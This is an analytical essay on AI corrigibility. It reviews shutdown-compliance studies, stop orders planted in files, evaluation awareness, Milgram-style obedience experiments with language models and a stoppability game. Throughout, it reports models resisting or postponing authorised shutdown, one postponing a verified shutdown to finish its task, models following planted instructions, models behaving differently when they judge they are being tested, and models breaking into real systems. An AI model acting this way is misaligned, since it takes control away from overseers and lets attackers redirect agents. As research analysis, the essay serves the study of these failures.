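Some of those failures were clerical errors. In nearly half of the non-compliant replies to plain requests on SWE-chat, almost all of them from Qwen, the model accepted the order but then sent the command to postpone. Even if we exclude half of Qwen's failures for this reason, the failure rate is still about 9%, six times the prediction.

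The stage of the work had a more regular effect on DeepSeek. Its non-compliance rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of a SWE-bench session to 6.1% in the last, and from 1.0% to 8.7% on Terminal-Bench. It also rose between the early and late parts of SWE-chat sessions. This looks like an if-then profile that carries over between settings, with DeepSeek becoming less likely to stop as the work progresses. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench instead fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it became less suspicious of the requests. The main concern for operators is therefore late interruptions when using DeepSeek, and early ones when using Qwen for command-line work.

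### What the signature check changes

The most striking contrast in the main table is in Fable 5's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench, which was 0% with the signature check and 23.0% without it. Anyone who saw only the first figure would think Fable 5 the most corrigible of the seven models.

The two figures are scored differently, however. In the runs without the check, every reply that failed to register a stop counted as non-compliance, including those that would have counted as neither in the main tests. It is fairer to compare how often each model failed to register a stop. Fable 5's rate still rose sharply, from 6.1% with the check to 23.0% without it. DeepSeek's fell from 28.5% to 6.7%, possibly because the longer instructions for the signature check were harder for it to follow.

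A change in the average rate doesn't show whether the models keep their order. The correlations below do not appear in the paper and are a new calculation from its rates. Rank the models on Terminal-Bench from 1, the most non-compliant, to 7:

| Model | Rank with check | Rank without check | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini | 4 | 6 | 4 |
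| Grok | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Fable | 7 | 3 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 32. With $n = 7$ models, the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{192}{336} \approx 0.43.$$

The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.81 between SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench when both have the check. So switching benchmarks changed the order less than removing the check did, even though it meant different tasks and software. On SWE-bench, however, removing the check barely changed the order, with a correlation of about 0.88.

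Differences in scoring explain some of this but not all. If every failure to register a stop counts in both conditions, the correlation is about 0.85 between benchmarks and about 0.54 between having and lacking the check on Terminal-Bench. Removing one model, Fable 5, would also raise the 0.43 to 0.71. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.43 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so these figures can't establish that the check affects the models' order more than the benchmark does.

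### Why 0.81 is not comparable with 0.23

The 0.81 can't be compared directly with the correlation of about 0.23 that Hartshorne and May found between children's scores on different honesty tests, for several reasons. So we can't conclude that models are much more consistent than those children.

The children's figure is a correlation between single tests, while each model's rate is an average over about 3,000 requests, and averaging raises correlations. If we chose one of the seven models at random and gave it a single request on each benchmark, the correlation between the two outcomes, calculated from the published rates, would be only about 0.02. But that number would be just as misleading in the other direction, because models nearly always stop. Most pairs of results are therefore identical whichever model we choose, and a single pair gives little information about how the models differ.

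There were also thousands of children, enough to estimate even a weak correlation reliably. The seven models are not a representative sample of any particular population. Biyani and colleagues chose some of the strongest available models as well as the fairly small Qwen, and a wide range of ability can make a ranking look stable. Similarly, seven people, some very honest and some very dishonest, would be a poor sample for measuring how consistent human honesty is.

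A fair comparison would need many models, tests in which failure is neither very rare nor very common, and the same amount of averaging as in the human data. Until somebody collects such data, the claim that models are more consistent than people is no better supported than the claim that they are less consistent.

### Faults and reasonable doubts

Corrigibility concerns only authorised orders, so we need to know what the model could tell about an order's source before we count its refusal as a fault. Defenders of human character traits made a similar point about how the children understood their tests, but in experiments on models, the experimenters can control the evidence about who gave the order.

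The clearest faults are refusals after the model has verified the shutdown request. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted", although the order said to stop immediately. An agent that makes its own exceptions for nearly finished work is hard to rely on when the work itself is the problem, even if a human employee might be forgiven for doing the same.

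Other models doubted the request and didn't use the means they had to settle the doubt. On Terminal-Bench, suspicion was the most common stated reason for not stopping, at 38.6% of non-compliant replies. Most of the suspicious replies came from Qwen, and few of them followed a check. (Another AI model sorted these reasons from what the agents wrote, so they may not be the real causes.)

This accounts for much of the gap between Qwen's two rates. Qwen verified 96.1% of requests on SWE-bench but only 63.2% on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, its non-compliance rate was 1.8% after a successful check and 28.7% otherwise. If it had verified as often there as on SWE-bench, and these two rates had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been

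$$0.961 \times 1.8\% + 0.039 \times 28.7\% \approx 2.8\%,$$

instead of 11.7%. The two rates might not have stayed the same, because the model chose when to check, and it may have skipped the check in just those cases where it had already decided to carry on. A developer could find out by making the check automatic. If Qwen's rate then fell to about 3%, most of its apparent resistance on Terminal-Bench would have been unresolved doubt.

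A model has more reason to doubt a shutdown request when there is no signature check. On Terminal-Bench the request appeared at the end of the terminal's output, where text from an untrusted file might also appear. To test whether models could distinguish a real request from such text, the researchers hid the overseer's order in files and query results that the agent read during its work. An agent failed this test if it stopped. The table compares these planted orders with direct requests in the same words, also without a signature check.

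| Model | Stopped on direct requests | Stopped on planted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check the source of a shutdown request trade one failure for the other, either ignoring genuine requests or obeying planted ones. Their overall rates support this, but several models did better in this comparison. Fable 5 obeyed nearly every direct order from the overseer and ignored nearly every planted one, as a corrigible agent should. Gemini would look better than Fable 5 in a test that used only genuine requests, but it stopped for most of the planted ones. With about 50 direct and 32 planted requests per model, small differences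 in the table mean little, but the difference between Fable 5 and Gemini on planted requests is large.

Doubt about authority does little to excuse some of Fable 5's other failures. Without the check, it failed to stop after 70% of budget warnings on Terminal-Bench, but after only 2% of the same warnings on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench the warning replaced the terminal's latest output, while on Terminal-Bench it came after that output, where a model might more easily mistake it for a routine notice. If so, whoever designed the channel for the request is partly at fault. Either way, the operator's remedy is to send stop requests through a channel that nothing else can write to.

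### When a model recognises a test

A test is a kind of situation, and models can often recognise one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. For each of three large developers, the newest model scored higher than that developer's other models.

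That measures what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues leave open whether models think about it unprompted and act on it. They do cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to recognising a test, so recognition can affect how models behave.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign of recognition, and the internal signal hardly predicted which replies did.

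A model can disobey a shutdown order in a test but obey one in real use, because if it judges that nothing is at stake, it may treat the order as part of a puzzle. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will stop when tested and carry on in real use. Google DeepMind examined runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply. Under the original instructions, the model had considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of these runs, compared with 89% when the instructions had told it in advance to comply. There is no matching figure for the runs in which it complied, so we can't tell whether these suspicions caused the failures.

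A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems. None of the incidents involved a shutdown request, but a model that ignores orders it believes to be simulated could ignore a real shutdown request by the same mistake.

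Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how much their transcripts looked like tests. They had two other models read the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from a test. With the shutdown exchange included, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. It was 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as the 0.81 the two models gave a separate set of real conversations. Before the shutdown request, the SWE-chat average was 0.43, so the request itself made those transcripts look much more like tests.

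SWE-chat's overall rate of non-compliance lay between those of the other two settings, although its tests were the hardest to recognise. If recognising a test made models more obedient, we might expect SWE-chat to have the highest rate. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the three settings also differ in their tasks, software and scoring, and the judges' impressions may not match those of the model being tested. A better experiment would use the same recorded session and request and change only the clues that it is a test, such as an unrealistic file name or a date that doesn't fit.

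### A design that would settle how general the disposition is

The existing studies vary many things at once. Researchers could separate their effects by copying the method that Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used in *Propensity Inference* to study other unapproved behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They built 11 scenarios and varied 12 features of each independently, including whether the AI's goals conflicted with people's and how much irrelevant material the scenario contained. They then ran 23 models more than 600,000 times and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour.

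When a conflict of goals clearly affected a model's behaviour in a scenario, it nearly always made misbehaviour more likely. The effect of irrelevant material varied by model family. It increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's. So a feature can have a consistent effect within one model family that doesn't help predict its effect on another.

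For shutdown, the features would include the kind of work, the wording, the stage of the task, the channel the request arrives through, whether the sender has authority, and how recognisable the test is. Every setting would need the same scoring. Let $p_{ms}$ be the probability that model $m$ fails to stop in situation $s$. Its log-odds can be written as

$$\log \frac{p_{ms}}{1 - p_{ms}} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms},$$

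where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how resistant the model is in general, $b_s$ is how hard the situation is for every model, and $c_{ms}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model in that situation. If $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the variances of $a$ and $c$, the share

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

measures how far differences between models carry over from one situation to another. A share near 1 would mean that a model that resists more than others in one kind of work does so everywhere, and a share near 0 would mean that its record in one kind of work says nothing about its place in the next. Unlike the 0.81, this measure allows for chance variation in each rate, so it doesn't rise merely because the researchers ran more tests.

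Seven models are too few to estimate well how far obeying a shutdown request depends on the situation. Developers could add many more by including earlier versions and separately trained copies, though related models would add less information than unrelated ones. Authorised and unauthorised requests would need separate estimates, because otherwise a model that shut down for anyone who asked would look the most corrigible.

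Even if the share were 1, an operator could not predict from it how often her model will stop in new kinds of work, because $b_s$ could be large. For example, every model might be much worse at stopping during a database migration. The researchers would therefore also have to check their predictions on kinds of work they had left out. This part of the design bears most directly on whether to ascribe corrigibility broadly or one kind of situation at a time.

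Because failures are rare, the design needs many runs. Adjusting the scenarios until failures appear would reduce that number but could bias the results. Järviniemi and colleagues made such adjustments because their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour. If researchers adjusted a shutdown test this way until a model ignored the request, and then changed the wording, the model would probably comply more often afterwards even if the new wording had no effect, because they had picked the original partly for a chance run of failures. They might then wrongly credit the new wording. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying each adjustment on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models, but they accept that the finished scenarios are still less typical of ordinary use. Researchers studying shutdown could estimate actual failure rates only from a separate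 set of ordinary recorded sessions, chosen before anyone had seen how the models behaved in them.

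## Whether Milgram's kind of obedience counts as corrigibility

A model fails a shutdown test when it doesn't do what an authorised person tells it to. About two-thirds of Milgram's participants failed in the opposite way, by obeying the man in charge all the way to 450 volts. If corrigibility is simply deference to the people in charge, these men were highly corrigible, and the experiment that situationists cite most is a reason to be wary of corrigibility.

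### Orders to continue and orders to stop

The four conditions set by Soares and colleagues concern correction, modification and shutdown. They don't require an agent to carry out every task it is given. A model in Milgram's laboratory could refuse to press another switch and still be corrigible, as long as it then let the experimenter turn it off or retrain it. The experimenter ordered the men to continue, so their obedience is weak evidence of what they would have done if he had told them to stop.

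Milgram did try that. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the results of 21 of his 23 conditions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying. In one, the experimenter told the participant to stop while the learner urged him to go on. In the other, the experimenter and the learner swapped roles, so the experimenter received the shocks. Each condition had 20 participants, and all 40 obeyed the experimenter.

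It is tempting to conclude that people are almost perfectly corrigible. But these participants probably had little wish to go on. When Milgram let people choose the voltage themselves, only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. A better measure of deference is how much an order changes what people do:

$$D_{\text{go}} = P(\text{continue} \mid \text{told to continue}) - P(\text{continue} \mid \text{no order}),$$

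$$D_{\text{stop}} = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{told to stop}) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{no order}).$$

In the comparable version with orders to continue, 25 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, so $D_{\text{go}}$ is about 0.625 − 0.025 = 0.60. For orders to stop, $D_{\text{stop}}$ is about 1 − 0.975 = 0.025. These figures are rough because the conditions differed in other ways. The order to stop could change the behavior of very few participants, because nearly all of them would have stopped without it.

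A coding agent halfway through a repair is in the reverse position, since its task gives it a reason to carry on. The closest human parallel would be an order to stop doing something that benefits the person doing it. *When the brain says "No!"* describes such an experiment. In each of two sessions in a brain scanner, participants heard 80 orders to give somebody a real, mildly painful shock and 40 orders not to. They earned €0.05 for every shock, so obeying an order not to shock cost them a little money.

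What Milgram's result implies about corrigibility depends on why people obeyed. If they had a general tendency to defer to authority, a model with the same tendency should obey orders to stop as well as orders to continue. But Grzyb and Dolinski mention another explanation, which is that people tend to continue an activity once they have begun it. A model with that tendency would also press every switch in a Milgram experiment, but it would be worse than most at stopping, so its obedience there would be a bad sign for shutdown.

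The relevant difference is between orders that limit or correct an agent and orders that use it to do something to somebody else. The word "stop" doesn't settle which kind an order is. "Stop checking the dosage" could make a medical agent more dangerous, and an order to accept retraining doesn't tell the agent to stop anything. Potham and Harms, who count it as a failure when an agent gives away food it should have thrown out, want agents to defer to both kinds of order, so a model built to their standard would have less reason to refuse Milgram's experimenter.

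### Why the participants went on

Milgram theorized that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they concentrate on carrying out instructions and lose sight of the consequences. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue instead that the participants were "engaged followers" who gave shocks because they believed in the study's scientific purpose and identified with the experimenter who represented it. On this account, participants who identified more with the learner refused.

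Part of their evidence is that nearly everyone refused to continue when the experimenter stopped appealing to science and gave a direct order ("You have no other choice, you must go on"). This was the last of his four replies to a hesitant participant, and the only direct order. In Burger's shorter version, everyone who heard it refused. Participants heard it only after resisting the other three replies, so they may just have been the most stubborn. But *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) cites an experiment that gave different people different replies, and the direct order was still the least effective.

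*Shock Treatment* also reports a restaging of Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors, who played characters they had developed with a director and didn't know what the study was about. The characters gave stronger shocks when the actors identified more with the experimenter than with the learner. But the sample was small, and the actors described their loyalties afterwards, so they may have been making sense of what they had already done. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested the theory by telling people that an online version of the task would advance either neuroscience or social science. They expected neuroscience to seem more like real science. People completed more trials for neuroscience in two studies, but not in a third.

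Direction from the experimenter does work. Across the 21 conditions that *Meta-Milgram* analyses, participants were more likely to reach 450 volts when somebody told them to raise the voltage than when they chose the voltage themselves. They followed directions readily but resisted when told that they had no choice.

The recordings of Milgram's sessions also cast doubt on the engaged-follower theory. In *Please continue*, Kaposi (2021) examined 140 of them and found that the experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire participants. "Please continue" accounted for nearly three-quarters of his scripted replies and almost always worked, whereas participants tended to leave when he argued.

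Kaposi and David Sumeghy (2026) then checked whether participants in 136 sessions had followed the instructions for the memory test. For each shock, the participant, acting as teacher, had to complete a sequence of steps: read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* that participants who went to 450 volts broke this procedure in 48.4% of sequences, and none kept to it throughout. Those who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of sequences.

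Obedient participants' most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was still protesting, so he couldn't hear it and would get another shock. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that obedient participants did this during 28.7% of protests, compared with 9.4% for the others. Violations became more common as the sessions went on, and those who refused left early, so timing may explain part of the overall gap. But the obedient participants talked over the learner more often at every point where he protested. The recordings don't show whether the cause was stress, forgetfulness or something else.

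None of this looks much like corrigibility. Engaged followers cooperate because they share the experimenter's purpose, but an operator most needs an agent to accept correction when the agent thinks she is wrong. If Kaposi and Sumeghy are right, the obedient participants also followed instructions poorly. They reliably gave the shocks, the one thing the experimenter insisted on, but neglected the steps that were supposed to give the shocks a purpose. The experimenter rarely corrected them, so the recordings contain little evidence about whether they would have accepted correction.

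### Milgram's experiment with language models

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, put 11 open models in the teacher's place and scripted the messages from the experimenter and the learner. The shock generator had 12 buttons instead of Milgram's 30 switches. After each wrong answer, the model had to begin its reply with a word showing whether it pressed the next button or refused. The experimenter urged it to continue after each of its first five refusals in a session, and a sixth ended the session.

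Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things:

- whether the model could see its own earlier comments or only a record of its presses and refusals;
- whether the experimenter's fifth prompt threatened to shut the model down;
- whether the program pressed every other button itself and recorded the press as the model's own.

Each model was run 30 times under each of the eight combinations, for a total of 2,640 runs. The models gave the final shock in 800 of these, or 30%, but the rate varied greatly between models. The table shows the number of final shocks, with 120 runs per model in each column.

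| Model | Comments kept | Comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 113 | 117 |
| Gemma 3n | 83 | 119 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock, though it usually went about halfway. The highest button it pressed averaged between 5.2 and 7.3, depending on the condition. However, refusing to continue doesn't guarantee that a model will stop when asked, since the later Kimi K3 often carried on in the command-line shutdown tests without a signature check.

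Removing the comments affected DeepSeek-V3 most. With no shutdown threat and no automatic presses, it gave the final shock in 0 of 30 runs when it could see its earlier comments and in 18 of 30 when it couldn't. Something similar may have happened to Milgram's participants. Robbins notes that the obedient ones skipped the voltage announcement more often, and suggests that they had stopped telling themselves what they were doing. Their silence could have resulted from distress rather than caused their obedience, but the researchers controlled whether DeepSeek saw its comments, so removing them clearly made it more obedient. Developers who trim an agent's history to save money may be removing the doubts that would have made it refuse.

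Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models partly just continue the pattern of their own recent actions. The automatic presses should have strengthened that pattern, and the share of runs that ended in the final shock rose from 26% to 35% when they were added. But the automatic presses also gave the model half as many opportunities to refuse, which might explain the rise by itself. Hiding the record of past presses, as Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest, would be a better test.

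Other evidence points to deference. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that AI agents with lower status in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. If the models were only continuing a pattern, their status shouldn't matter.

The threat of shutdown made almost no difference. Models gave the final shock in 406 of 1,320 runs with the threat and 394 without it. A model strongly disposed to avoid shutdown might have given more shocks to stay on, so the result is somewhat reassuring. But the threat came only with the fifth prompt, and the most obedient models seldom resisted long enough to receive it.

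Some of the obedience came from the software around the models. Between 33% and 62% of gpt-oss-120b's replies, depending on the condition, broke the required format. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think that most of these were refusals, though they haven't checked. The program discarded these replies and prompted the model again, so a model could comply after its refusal was discarded. An operator's stop request can also fail because the model's reply is in the wrong format.

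Researchers at the University of Haifa reported a much higher rate of obedience in July 2026. Ziv Ben-Zion told CTech in *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* that AI agents went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. The models included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a version of Kimi. If those were the only four and each had 20 runs, Kimi must have gone to 450 volts at least three times, because the other three could account for only 60 of the 63 obedient runs. That would conflict with the other study, in which Kimi-K2.5 never went that far, though the version of Kimi and the instructions may have differed.

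### Whether a pretend shock tests the same thing

Most of Milgram's participants believed that they were hurting somebody, whereas a model in these experiments only writes that it has pressed a button and may well recognise that there is no learner. Milgram's experiment is so famous that the training data almost certainly includes descriptions of it. A model that recognises the experiment might refuse because refusing is the admirable choice, or comply because nobody gets hurt.

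A language model in a Milgram experiment might also copy the human result. When an agent in the Haifa study objected that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cast the model as a teacher called Alice and wrote her opening lines. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model predicts what a character would do next, a high rate of obedience could mean only that the model predicts a person in Milgram's laboratory would obey.

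Ben-Zion emphasises that the agents later judged the stronger shocks to be less moral. This shows they could tell right from wrong in the scenario, but not that they thought it was real.

Still, people who know that a victim isn't real can behave much as Milgram's participants did. *Shock Treatment* describes an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues in which participants gave shocks to a computer-generated character. Their behaviour and bodily reactions resembled those of Milgram's participants. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* recommends avoiding pretence altogether by using real electric shocks and no cover story.

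For a model, the equivalent would be a tool that does real but minor harm to somebody who has agreed to it, for example by slowing down a volunteer's computer. Results from pretend shocks are more useful for comparing conditions, such as DeepSeek with and without its comments, than for estimating how often a model would hurt a real person. Even the comparisons could mislead if changing the history also changes how fictional the scene seems.

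### Accepting a stop order without being easy to exploit

A model that follows every instruction is easy to stop, but it is also easy to misuse. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, looked for models that avoid both problems. They used a game based on Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one marshmallow at once or two if they waited. The game lasts up to 15 rounds, and in each round the model chooses to take or wait. There are two versions:

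- Taking earns one marshmallow and waiting to the end earns two. The user orders the model to take. The share of games in which it obeys, $c_A$, measures how exploitable it is.
- Taking earns one marshmallow for that round and every later one, so a model that takes at once gets 15. Waiting to the end earns three. The user orders the model to wait. The share of games in which it obeys, $c_P$, measures how stoppable it is.

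Bühler and colleagues average the two rates into a compliance index,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_A + c_P}{2}.$$

They also report the rates separately, because a model could have an index of 0.5 by being stoppable but not exploitable, or the reverse.

They tested 12 models with 20 games of each version. Seven models mostly obeyed both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini disobeyed both almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 ignored every order to take and obeyed every order to wait, which is the combination an operator would want. The remaining model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, usually waited for 14 rounds and then took a marshmallow in the last one, believing it had finished waiting, so it only appeared to be exploitable but not stoppable.

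Bühler and colleagues conclude that a model can accept being stopped without being exploitable. But the two successful Claude models waited in every game, so a model that always waited, regardless of the orders and the payoffs, would get exactly the same scores. Playing the second version without any order would help to show whether the models were responding to the order. If they then took the marshmallow, the order must have made them wait. Even then, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

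Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the family, at least didn't simply like waiting. It took the marshmallow in 19 of the 20 games in which the user told it to wait, and in 11 of them it called the instruction a test or a manipulation. That is a poor sign for whether it would stop when told to, because a model that suspects manipulation whenever an order lowers its score will suspect most orders to stop.

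The game is also very different from shutdown. An ordinary user gives the instruction, the model chooses by writing a word in its reply, and nothing happens outside the conversation. Bühler and colleagues accept that a model might choose differently if taking were a tool call with a real effect.

Still, the game suggests one way to separate the two qualities, which is to accept orders to hold back while questioning orders to act. The same person could then stop a model but not make it do harm. This would have protected Milgram's learner, but people could still exploit the model. For example, a burglar could switch off an agent that watches the alarms if it accepted orders to stop from anyone.

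Checking who gave the order would protect against the burglar, and some models already obey direct stop requests while ignoring those planted in files. But it would not have protected Milgram's learner, because the experimenter really was in charge. To be safe from both kinds of misuse, a model has to consider what it is being told to do as well as who is telling it.

### What a test would need

To tell corrigibility from mere compliance, researchers would need to give the same model several kinds of orders in otherwise identical situations. The table shows how five imaginary agents would respond to three of these kinds of orders.

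| Agent | Authorised order to stop useful work | Authorised order to continue harmful work | Unauthorised order to stop useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys anyone | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Carries on with whatever it is doing | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Prefers to do nothing | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Corrigible and obedient | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Corrigible but unwilling to do harm | Stops | Stops | Continues |

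No single column is enough to tell the agents apart, since four of the five pass an ordinary shutdown test and three of the five behave the same way in Milgram's experiment. Both corrigible agents meet the first condition set by Soares and colleagues, so anyone who wants a model to refuse harmful orders has to require that separately.

Real models will fall between these types, so each order has to be compared with a run that has no order, as in the calculation of $D_{\text{go}}$ and $D_{\text{stop}}$. The stop order has to interrupt something the model would otherwise have continued, and the harmful order has to ask for something it would otherwise have avoided. The scenario shouldn't resemble Milgram's, and the software has to recognise any form of refusal. Testers should also run the model with and without its earlier comments, since that made such a large difference for DeepSeek.

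Milgram's sessions ended when the participant refused. The test should continue after the model refuses, because a corrigible agent still has to accept correction. Suppose a model refuses to press the seventh button and the experimenter says he will replace it with one that won't refuse. If the model accepts being replaced, the learner will get the shock anyway, so a model that refused out of concern for the learner has a reason to resist.
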